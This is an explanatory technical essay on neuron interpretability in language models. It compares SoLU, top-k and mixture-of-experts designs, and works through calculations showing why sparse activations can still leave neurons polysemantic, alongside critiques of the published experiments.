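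One of them examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this interpretation. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from after LayerNorm, so his expectations could have influenced the sorting. Elhage and colleagues still thought the difference was real because it was so striking.

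The earlier four-neuron example shows how this can happen. LayerNorm raised the two-neuron feature's activation from 10% to 58% of the one-neuron feature's, so anyone inspecting the neuron would be far more likely to notice the two-neuron feature.

However, LayerNorm would amplify noise in the same way. If no feature strongly activates the layer on some token, LayerNorm divides by a small standard deviation, which makes all of the layer's small values larger, whether or not they mean anything. The left/right check therefore supports the idea that the strongest activations before LayerNorm don't fully describe the neuron. Showing that the unrelated activations represent useful features would also require removing them and testing whether the model's predictions got worse in a consistent way.

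### Strong activations and interpretability illusions

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper. They had hoped that a neuron that responds to one thing when firing strongly would usually also do so when firing weakly. Further experiments made them more pessimistic, especially for models designed to make strong activations monosemantic. They now think that ratings based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly are probably a poor guide for choosing between architectures.

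Raters judged neurons by their top examples, which SoLU affects directly. Top examples that share one feature might be a reasonable sign that a neuron in an ordinary model represents only that feature, but they are weaker evidence in a SoLU model, because SoLU can leave other features in the weak activations. The top examples can therefore improve much more than the neuron as a whole. Anthropic's later work examined the full range of activations, and the company moved away from architectural methods.

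*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already warned more generally that a neuron can appear to detect different things in different text collections. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the final-layer output of BERT, an earlier language model, rather than MLP neurons. In a collection of trivia questions, one coordinate appeared to detect song lyrics; in Wikipedia text, historical events; and in books, people taking objects out of containers. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text collections.

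A coordinate could produce this illusion if it had an activation of 10 for song lyrics, 7 for historical events and 5 for objects in containers. The top passages from each dataset would then show only the strongest feature in that dataset. Using a broad dataset prevents the interpretation from changing between datasets, but song lyrics could fill all the top passages and hide the other two features, as German text hid recipes in the earlier example.

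The SoLU experiment is good evidence that more neurons have a recognizable theme in their strongest activations, at least in models of up to 40 layers. It is much weaker evidence that more neurons are monosemantic across their whole activation range.

### Studies of SoLU models by other researchers

The largest outside study of SoLU neurons did not include a GELU model for comparison. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automatically described all 18,432 MLP neurons in a six-layer SoLU model, choosing SoLU because they expected it to reduce polysemanticity. Their method builds a description from half of the 20 passages that activate a neuron most strongly, then tests it on the other half.

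1. It finds the token with the highest activation in each passage and removes as much of the earlier text as possible while keeping at least half of that activation.
2. It replaces each remaining token in turn with a blank to find which ones matter.
3. It asks a second language model for likely substitutes for the important tokens, and keeps those on which the neuron still fires at more than half its original strength.
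4. It combines the results into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context that each one needs.

The graph can then predict where the neuron fires in the test passages. Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. They compared the graphs with a lookup table that records which tokens activated the neuron but ignores context. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and its best possible value is 1.

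| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Lookup table F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The fall in F1 doesn't necessarily mean that later neurons are more polysemantic. Foote and colleagues found that later neurons needed longer contexts and often responded to abstract ideas that many different words can express. Their graphs match exact tokens, so a graph would describe a neuron for "music" badly even if the neuron responded to nothing else. The finding about abstract ideas agrees with Elhage and colleagues' impression that early neurons respond to specific tokens and middle ones to more abstract concepts.

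Some neurons were clearly polysemantic even in the passages that activated them most strongly. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". Another neuron looked polysemantic because it fired on many unrelated tokens, but it fired only when they were part of a repeated sequence. A rater looking for a shared topic could easily have missed this pattern.

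Foote and colleagues also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs, including one pair in different layers. They suggest that superposition may spread features over several neurons, or that dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) may lead the network to learn redundant copies. These pairs involve at most 120 neurons, fewer than 1% of the model's neurons. If duplicates this close were similarly rare in the models from the blinded experiment, they would hardly affect the assumption that the ratings are independent.

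The test passages and the passages used to build the graphs came from the same top 20, so the scores have the same limitation as the human ratings. A graph could predict every strong firing correctly and still miss a second, weaker feature.

Brown and colleagues compared SoLU with GELU in the earlier experiment that joined halves of different models, and found a higher loss for SoLU-into-GELU than for the reverse. They chose this method because models with similar benchmark scores can have different internal representations, and they compared the result to earlier experiments that joined wide and narrow vision models. However, the linear map between the two halves can rotate the residual stream in any way, so the test can't detect whether features line up with individual neurons. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the human ratings.

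### SoLU in 2025 and 2026

No outside group appears to have repeated the blinded comparison, and SoLU has seen little use in recent language models. Foote and colleagues say their method, Neuron to Graph, also works with common activation functions, though polysemantic neurons might make its graphs less complete. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it calls the rarity of SoLU transformers a limitation of the method.

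Many newer models have gated activation functions, and *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for examining neurons, focuses on them for that reason. This may be an obstacle to wider use of SoLU. Elhage and colleagues tested SoLU as a replacement for GELU in ordinary MLP layers, so their ratings don't show whether it would help in a gated layer.

The forum post *minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition* reports that SoLU, one of 26 activation functions tested in the toy model of superposition, enforced sparsity. But the experiment used artificial features, so it can't confirm the ratings of language model neurons.

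The most substantial recent use of SoLU was in small image classifiers. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, inserted SoLU and a LayerNorm at the end of each block, just before its output joined the residual stream. They tested several block designs, mainly on the benchmark CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% with MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 blocks, but by only about 1% with ConvNeXt blocks.

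Hollard and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign that a design depends on interference between features. The type of normalization in the original block also mattered. In the MobileNet-style block, the drop shrank to 17% when LayerNorm replaced batch normalization, which rescales values using statistics from many images. SoLU may therefore have harmed some designs by making them harder to train.

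Hollard and colleagues' measurements of overlap also give little support to the idea that SoLU separates features. In the MobileNetV3 version, feature maps that were mostly close to orthogonal without SoLU became more closely aligned with it. The study doesn't show whether individual units became easier to understand, because it did not ask people to rate them. The results also may not apply to MLP neurons, because SoLU was added to the output of a block whose internal activation functions were left in place.

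Oskin's 2026 study is closer to the original aim of choosing an activation function for readability, but it did not include SoLU. Besides the GELU models, Oskin trained versions with ReLU, a sigmoid, and softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. With the sigmoid and softplus, a larger pre-activation always gives a larger activation. In these models, a neuron's weights could be used to identify the inputs that drove it, and this worked equally well throughout a ranked list. In the GELU model, it worked only for the strongest inputs. The disadvantage of sigmoid and softplus neurons is that their activations never reach zero.

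This kind of readability differs from what Elhage and colleagues rated. A neuron's weights could accurately identify all of its main inputs even if those inputs were unrelated. SoLU also lacks the property Oskin was testing. With the extra LayerNorm, it is equivalent to x·e^x, which has a minimum of −0.37 at x = −1 and rises on either side, so it doesn't preserve the order of negative pre-activations.

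## Why sparse activations alone may leave neurons polysemantic

SoLU shrinks weak activations without removing them, so features spread across many neurons can persist in those activations. Anthropic researchers later trained models in which only one neuron fires at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that this eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. The researchers had expected that monosemantic models would be possible but make worse predictions, and thought such models would still be useful for research. Instead, they concluded that architectural changes cannot make language models fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

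Their argument has four steps.

1. As a layer's activations become sparser, fewer neurons fire together, until only one does.
2. One can then study that neuron alone, together with the inputs that make it fire.
3. Under cross-entropy, a neuron that stands ambiguously for several features can give a lower loss than one that stands for a single feature and ignores the others.
4. Language models minimize cross-entropy, so training will generally favour the ambiguous neuron.

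An on-off neuron that fires for two features is polysemantic without superposition. Both features produce exactly the same vector, so later layers cannot tell them apart, although they usually can when features are in superposition.

### Four features and one neuron

Bricken and colleagues illustrate the third step with a model with a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Every input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The loss on an input is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

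| Neuron fires on | Prediction when it fires | Prediction when it is silent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1/4 for each token | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| A | A with certainty | 1/3 each for B, C and D | ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 |
| A and B | 1/2 each for A and B | 1/2 each for C and D | ln 2 = 0.69 |

The monosemantic neuron identifies A, but on the other three quarters of inputs it leaves three possible features. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss because it always narrows the four possible features to two, even though it never identifies which one is present.

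The same calculation works for larger layers. With m neurons, of which at most one fires, the layer has m + 1 states, counting the one where every neuron is silent. The n features therefore fall into m + 1 groups. In a group of g features, the model can do no better than give each token a probability of 1/g, at a loss of ln g. The group comes up in a share g/n of inputs, so the average loss is

Σ (g/n) ln g

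where the sum runs over the groups. Because g ln g grows faster than g, the loss is lowest when the groups are as equal as possible.

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, dividing the features evenly among the neurons and the silent state gives groups of nine or ten and a loss of 2.29. If each neuron responds to only one feature, the other 900 features all share the silent state, and the loss is 0.9 × ln 900 = 6.12. Without the layer, the loss would be ln 1,000 = 6.91, so monosemantic neurons reduce it by only about a sixth as much as polysemantic ones.

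This preference for polysemantic neurons depends on having too few neurons. With three neurons and four features, one neuron can fire for A, one for B and one for C, while no neuron fires for D. Every neuron is then monosemantic and the loss is zero, so merging any two features would raise the loss, to at least 0.35. With 1,000 features, the preference fades as the layer gets wider.

| Neurons for 1,000 features | Loss with even groups | Loss with one feature per neuron | Monosemantic neurons in the even arrangement |
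|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.29 | 6.12 | None |
| 500 | 0.69 | 3.11 | At most 2 |
| 900 | 0.14 | 0.46 | About 800 |
| 999 | 0 | 0 | 999 |

### Why squared error need not have this preference

Suppose the four-feature model instead has to output 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and its loss is the squared error. For a group of g features that the model can't tell apart, the best output is 1/g for each of their tokens, which gives an error of 1 − 1/g. A neuron for A alone leaves an error of 2/3 on three quarters of inputs, which averages 1/2 over all inputs. A neuron for A and B leaves an error of 1/2 on every input, which also averages 1/2.

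The tie holds for any number of equally common features. With n features and m neurons, the average squared error is 1 − (m + 1)/n however the features are grouped, as long as no group is empty. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the error is 0.899 in both arrangements. Going from a guess among ten tokens to a guess among 900 raises squared error only from 0.9 to 0.999, but it raises cross-entropy from 2.3 to 6.8.

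If one feature is more common than the rest, squared error is lower when that feature has its own neuron. For example, when A makes up 40% of inputs and three other features make up 20% each, the squared error is 0.40 for a neuron that fires only on A and 0.47 for one that fires on A and B. Cross-entropy is 0.66 for both.

Bricken and colleagues still expected sparsity to work in sparse autoencoders, which they train to reconstruct activations under squared error. They were less hopeful about the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, in which monosemantic and polysemantic solutions reached equal loss, because later work on more realistic tasks suggested that this equality was specific to the original task.

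### How the argument changes with more realistic assumptions

Real features differ greatly in frequency, but this helps only the most common ones get their own neurons. In the four-feature example, if B, C and D are equally common, giving A its own neuron lowers cross-entropy only when A makes up more than 40% of inputs. Suppose 1,000 features are distributed roughly like words, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 100 neurons, the best arrangement gives about 20 features their own neurons and leaves the other 980 or so to share about 80.

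The example also assumes that every feature predicts a different token, so it makes no difference which features share a neuron. In real text, some features predict similar tokens. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for single digits in base64 text and another for other base64 characters, and the two predicted nearly the same tokens. Merging them would make predictions only slightly worse, and a reader would probably interpret the merged neuron as a base64 neuron. Some merged neurons may therefore look monosemantic, but others won't, because unrelated contexts can also predict the same word.

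Real features also aren't mutually exclusive, as in the German recipe. Two independent features that are each present half of the time produce four equally common combinations. Suppose each combination predicts a different token. Two neurons that can't fire together have only three states, so the loss is at least ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. If both neurons can fire at once, each can represent one feature, and the loss can approach zero. Limiting a layer to one active neuron can therefore cause merging even when the layer has a neuron for every feature. Avoiding all merging would require a separate state for every combination, or 1,024 states for ten independent features.

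Superposition becomes possible again when more than one neuron can fire at once. If two of 100 neurons fire, there are 4,950 possible pairs, enough for each of 1,000 features that never occur together to have its own. Later layers can distinguish the pairs, so the loss can come close to zero. But each neuron takes part in 20 features on average. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of this kind in their toy model. They presumed that with more features, increasing sparsity would eventually lead to a dense binary code, in which ten neurons can distinguish 1,024 features.

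Dropping the on-off assumption also makes polysemantic neurons more useful. A single ReLU neuron could then handle four features almost perfectly by outputting 0 for A and 1, 2 and 3 for B, C and D. If the corresponding correct tokens are numbered t = 0 to t = 3, the model can give each token a score of 10ts − 5t², where s is the neuron's activation. This score is linear in s, as the model's output weights require, and is always highest for the correct token. The average loss after a softmax is about 0.01.

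Different activation strengths don't always represent different features, though. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on Python code in which the strength of one residual stream coordinate represented how deeply a list was nested.

The argument also assumes that the model has no other source of information, but in a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the MLP layer. Suppose the model can already tell from the residual stream whether the feature belongs to the pair A and B or the pair C and D. If a neuron represents A alone, the model still cannot distinguish C from D, and the loss is 0.35. A neuron that represents both A and C can reduce the loss to almost zero, because the model can use the residual stream to tell which of the two is present. Training can therefore lower the loss by combining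 features from unrelated contexts in one neuron.

### What the argument and the experiments establish

The four-feature example proves that sparse activations are not enough to make neurons monosemantic. In the example, activations are as sparse as possible and nothing is in superposition, but the best neuron is still polysemantic. This doesn't rule out an architecture that produces monosemantic language models, because the example fixes the number of neurons too low.

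The experiments add evidence that polysemanticity without superposition also occurs in trained models. Brian Chen, who ran them, trained models whose neurons typically fired in isolation and showed that the neurons were still polysemantic. He then devised the four-feature example to explain why. Bricken and colleagues gave no widths, losses or interpretability ratings for these models, so readers can't tell how many of the neurons were polysemantic or whether a wider layer would have had fewer. The result is credible, but it can't support a general conclusion about architectures.

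*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists sparser activation functions as a plausible approach, although it notes that many attempts to make activations interpretable performed worse than ordinary models and allowed superposition to return.

### Adding neurons

If polysemanticity comes from having too few neurons, the natural fix is to widen the layer while keeping its activations sparse. Width provides enough neurons for every feature, and sparsity limits how many features the layer can represent as combinations of neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found that neurons were much more interpretable in a wide top-k model than in an ordinary model of the same width.

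Even when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, some features may share a neuron by chance and never separate. If two of 1,000 equally common features share an on-off neuron, separating them lowers the average loss by only (2/1,000) × ln 2, or about 0.0014, and training may never make so small an improvement. The incentive may be even weaker when neurons can fire at different strengths, because one neuron can then distinguish several features by responding to each with a different strength.

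The main drawback of giving each feature its own neuron is the number of parameters required, because language models seem to have far more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer with 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 entries. Their largest autoencoder had room for 131,072 features, and they kept finding rarer features as they increased the autoencoder's size. An MLP layer with 131,072 neurons would need about 34 million weights, compared with 0.13 million in the original layer.

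For a layer of 10,000 neurons, they estimated that an autoencoder 100 times as wide would have about 20 billion parameters. An MLP layer as wide as the autoencoder would have fewer parameters, because it takes its input from the narrower residual stream. If the original layer had the same ratio of neurons to residual stream entries as their small model, the wider layer would have 5 billion weights, compared with 50 million in the original.

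These figures may overstate the number of neurons required, because autoencoders can split one feature into many. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. They suspect that many of these distinctions are real, because a feature for "the" in physics can allow sharper predictions than separate features for "the" and for physics. They also suggest that a model may have no definite number of features, in which case no particular width would be enough.

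Some of the added neurons also go unused, as in the top-k autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues reset inactive neurons every 1,000 training steps, but 3.5% of neurons were still dead in a model with 8,192 neurons per layer and eight active at a time. Doubling the width raised that share to 22.9%, so the wider model had only about 60% more working neurons.

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the computation that a wide layer requires by dividing the layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and using a router to send each token to only a few of them. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP layer in which most neurons are zero. If a router divided 1,000 features evenly among ten experts with 100 neurons each, every feature could have its own neuron. With each token sent to one expert,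 the model would compute only 100 neurons per token, though it would still have to store all 1,000.

Routing alone doesn't make neurons monosemantic, because many neurons within an expert can still fire together. Yang and colleagues therefore used ReLU in each expert and designed the router to prefer experts with few active neurons. In their experiments on chess games, the highest sparsity did not always give the most interpretable neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that expert neurons are significantly less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary MLP layers. This fits the argument about width, since each expert handles only some of the inputs.

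Another way to add neurons is to give each one fewer connections, so that the model can be widened without adding nonzero weights. In the sparsest models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training and running these models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because many neurons died. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that widening the model from thousands of units to millions might fix this, but also that a little superposition might be fundamentally advantageous. Settling the question would require much larger models, and in late 2026 Barez and colleagues still described weight-sparse models as difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

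## Language models trained with top-k activations

Top-k activations, which Makhzani and Frey used in autoencoders in 2013, keep only the k largest values in a layer. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models with them. The best evidence that this makes neurons more readable comes from Korznikov and colleagues. Neurons in their small top-k model scored much higher for readability than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, but the top-k model needed eight times as many neurons per layer.

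### Training when most neurons are off

If a layer's pre-activations are (4, 3, 1, 2) and k is 2, the layer outputs (4, 3, 0, 0). Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Raising neuron 4's pre-activation from 2 to 2.1 doesn't change the output, so the gradient for its input weights is zero. The gradient for its output weights is also zero because they multiply an activation of zero. This input therefore updates only the weights of neurons 1 and 2, even if activating neuron 4 would have improved the prediction. If neuron 4's pre-activation rises just above 3, the output jumps to about (4, 0, 0, 3), but the gradient before the jump doesn't reflect this change.

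A neuron outside the top k receives no gradient, and neither does a ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation. However, a ReLU neuron only has to be positive on some inputs to receive a gradient, whereas a neuron in a layer that keeps eight of 8,192 values has to exceed nearly all the others. Neurons die when they are never among the top eight, because they can then change only indirectly, such as when changes in earlier layers alter their input.

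Researchers have tried several remedies. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, tightened the rule gradually, using

y = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·TopK(f(x))

where f is an ordinary function such as ReLU and α falls from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. When α is 0.5, the example gives (4, 3, 0.5, 1), so the losing neurons still receive half of their usual gradient. Takahashi and colleagues found that this greatly improved convergence. It protects neurons only early in training, though, because the losers receive nothing once α reaches zero.

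Korznikov and colleagues used resampling instead. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to any neuron that had fired on fewer than five in a million tokens. The average neuron in their main model fires on about one token in 1,000, so resampling affects only neurons that fire less than about 1/200 as often as average. New weights give a neuron another chance to be among the top k but don't guarantee it, and some neurons stayed dead.

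A third remedy changes the gradient without changing the selection. Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, added small gating networks that score the neurons and keep only those with the k highest scores. When computing gradients, they replaced this hard choice with a softmax over the scores:

w_i = e^((x_i − γ)/T) / Σ_j e^((x_j − γ)/T)

Here T is the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one, and γ is the midpoint between them. For scores of (4, 3, 1, 2) and k = 2, T is 1 and the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.03 and 0.09. Losing neurons therefore receive some gradient, and the one with a score of 2 receives more than the one with a score of 1. The threshold γ has no effect, since it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. T makes the weight of the lowest-scoring winner e times that of the highest-scoring loser, however close their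 scores are.

### Exact zeros and spread-out features

In a SoLU model, LayerNorm can enlarge the small activations that SoLU leaves behind, which may let superposed features through. A top-k activation avoids this by setting every neuron outside the top k to exactly zero. LayerNorm subtracts the same mean from all these zeros and divides them by the same number, so they stay equal to one another. Later layers therefore can't recover which of the zeroed neurons had a pre-activation of 2 and which had 1.

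However, top-k limits how many neurons are active, not how weakly they can activate. In the earlier SoLU example, one feature had pre-activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) and another was spread over two neurons as (1, 1, 0, 0). With k = 2, the second feature passes through at full strength when it occurs alone, whereas SoLU would shrink it from a length of 1.41 to 0.52. If each of the two neurons also represents a feature of its own, both are polysemantic. Top-k removes a spread-out feature only if it uses more than k neurons or occurs alongside stronger features, so keeping k small matters more here than setting the other activations to zero.

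Yang and colleagues tested whether exact zeros matter in their chess models, which used ReLU rather than top-k to produce the zeros within each expert. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the average number of nonzero activations from about 166 to 4,091, though this count exaggerates the change because many of the additional activations may be tiny. A score for how well the units reveal the position on the board fell from 0.84 to 0.74, while a second score, called coverage, fell only from 0.43 to 0.40.

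### The trade-off between width and sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer applies ReLU and then top-k in every MLP layer. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 entries. They trained it for about 4.9 billion tokens on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. They varied the number of neurons per layer from 256 to 16,384 and set k to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit, which gave 35 models. Every model used the same random seed and was trained on the data in the same order, so chance differences between runs should matter less than usual, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the results would vary with another seed.

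The loss fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while halving k raises it by about 1%. To keep the loss constant when k falls from 64 to 8, the layer has to become about 8^0.4, or 2.3, times as wide. The confidence intervals for the two exponents allow anything from about 1.9 to 3.

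The formula explains 94% of the variation in loss, but its errors are sizable compared with the effects being studied. For the main model (M = 32, k = 8), it predicts a loss of 1.44, whereas the actual loss was 1.466. This error is about two thirds of the improvement the formula predicts from doubling the width. Widening the layers may also help less when k is very small, because many of the added neurons die.

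The factor of 2.3 also compares one sparse model with another. The ordinary model that matched the main top-k model had 1,024 neurons per layer, compared with 8,192, so going from no limit to k = 8 required eight times the width. If MLP layers hold two thirds of a model's parameters, making them eight times as wide multiplies the total by about 5.7. Computing the layer's output from its activations takes little compute because only eight neurons contribute, but a simple implementation still has to compute all 8,192 pre-activations to find them.

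Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models already expand the effective width of MLP layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. An eightfold increase in width may therefore be computationally feasible, although routing restricts which neurons can compete. A token sent to one expert can't activate a neuron in another, even if that neuron would have had the largest value in the layer.

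### Scores for individual neurons

To compare neurons, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 from each model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, described each neuron after seeing the passages that activated it most. It then used only the description to classify 20 new passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that didn't. The score is the share it classified correctly.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
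|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Ordinary, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Top-k, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The top-k model's score is 43% higher than the loss-matched baseline's, or 3.5 times as high if both are measured above chance. Width alone can't explain this, because going from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised the ordinary model's score by 0.06, and adding top-k at the larger width raised it by another 0.20. The ordinary models use ReLU, which already produces exact zeros for negative pre-activations, so the additional gain seems to come from making neurons compete strictly for a few active places.

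The score is less informative about whether the neurons are monosemantic, because the experimenters chose activating passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired, which leaves out many weak responses. The earlier imaginary neuron fires at 10 on German text and at 2 on equally common recipes, so on average about 8.3 of its ten activating passages would be German and 1.7 would be recipes. A judge given the description "German text" would misclassify only the recipes, so this polysemantic neuron would score about 0.92, above the top-k model's average.

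Sparsity may also make the test easier. If a neuron fires on only one token in 1,000, a random passage that doesn't activate it will usually look nothing like the passages that do. But a neuron that fires on half of all tokens probably fails to fire on many passages that closely resemble its activating ones. Choosing non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones would make the comparison fairer.

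Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons themselves and found a specific concept for each one. One neuron responded to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story, and another to loud noises. If only 86% of all the neurons had such a concept, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all 20 neurons in a random sample had one. Unlike the SoLU raters, Korznikov and colleagues knew which model the neurons came from, and they did not rate neurons from an ordinary model for comparison.

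They did publish examples at several strengths, including about a tenth of each neuron's maximum. The neuron for morals still fired on lessons at that level. Another neuron fired most strongly on the colon or dash before something surprising, such as when a child in the garden sees something strange. At a tenth of its maximum, it also fired on "that" in a sentence about a princess's tired brother, and on "It" at the start of a remark that throwing away a telephone was foolish. So at least one of the 20 neurons has weak activations that don't fit its description. These may be noise or a second feature, and only an experiment that removes them could distinguish these possibilities.

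### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Readable neurons are more useful if a few of them can explain a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of neurons that reproduce one of the model's predictions. After the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. The researchers ranked the neurons by their effect on this probability, then searched for a small set that preserved it with all other neurons set to zero.

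Eleven neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the original probability of "eat". Early neurons responded to words such as "for" and "something", others represented the character's name and hunger, and later ones made "eat" more likely. Setting only those 11 neurons to zero cut the probability to a fifth of its original value, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. Forcing the hunger neuron to a large negative value made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely, which is good evidence that the model uses the neuron as its description implies.

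Across 16 prompts, 15 circuits reached the 95% level with at most 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. A circuit can reproduce a prediction without containing every cause of it. For a prompt ending in "looked in the", three neurons were enough to preserve the prediction "mirror", but removing them left "mirror" with 91% of its original probability, so the model evidently had other ways to produce the same answer.

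These circuits are small partly because top-k limits how many neurons can be active. With k = 8 and five layers, at most 40 neurons are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt involves at most 400 activations. Setting a neuron to zero is also a natural intervention in this model, because nearly all neurons are already zero. In an ordinary network, setting hundreds of neurons to zero can produce a state that never occurred in training. Korznikov and colleagues didn't search for circuits in the loss-matched ordinary model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much top-k reduced circuit size.

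### Compressing the sparse layer

To see what happens when a layer has to produce nearly the same outputs with fewer neurons, Korznikov and colleagues next trained a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a top-k layer with 8,192. The dense layer's squared error was 7.8% of the variance. They measured the average activity of the dense neurons while each top-k neuron was active, and the average activity of the top-k neurons while each dense neuron was active.

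About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. These figures are roughly consistent, because there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones and 20 × 8 is 160. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

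The weights showed the same mixing. When a dense neuron combined sparse neurons, a weighted average of the sparse neurons' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's weight vectors, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Sparse neurons that often fired together also tended to map to the same dense neurons.

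This is more realistic than the toy models of superposition, because the features came from training on text. But the figure of 150 may be too high. Several sparse neurons fire on each token, so a dense neuron that responds to one of them is also counted as responding to the others. The dense layer was also trained only to minimize squared error on the sparse layer's outputs. In a complete language model trained on cross-entropy, a dense layer of the same width might divide the features among its neurons differently.

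Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model for an unusually direct test of methods that decompose a trained model. Each output of the sparse model's MLP layer is a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, each with the same number of units and the same k as that layer.

| Method | Error, as a share of variance | Average cosine similarity to the true output vectors |
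|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

The sparse autoencoder therefore reconstructed about 96% of the variance with directions that were typically around 60 degrees from the real ones. This is better than chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24, but it is poor for a structure that suits the method so well. The transcoder did better than the autoencoder, including with other values of k and other sparsity rules. Low reconstruction error did not mean that the autoencoder had found the vectors the model uses, which strengthens the case for building sparsity into a model.

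### Top-k on the residual stream

Takahashi and colleagues apply top-k to the output of whole transformer layers, so the neurons they describe are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons in an MLP layer. Top-k gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with these coordinates.

Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 24 layers and residual streams of 1,024 or 2,048 entries on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. All but the last two layers kept only 64 values. Their results show that top-k materially harms performance, although they concluded that it does not. The table gives the 24-layer models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) and their accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

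| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2,048 entries | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% | 53.2% |
| Top-k, 2,048 entries | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary, 1,024 entries | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% | 48.9% |

Top-k cut accuracy almost in half on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, and 50% on WinoGrande. The models score similarly on WinoGrande only because all of them are near chance. An ordinary model with the same width and eight layers had a perplexity of 11.22, which is lower, and so better, than that of the 24-layer top-k model.

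The ordinary model with 1,024 entries had nearly the same loss as the larger top-k model, but it answered 56% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with 33% for the top-k model. Doubling the width therefore made up for the increase in perplexity but not for the drop in accuracy.

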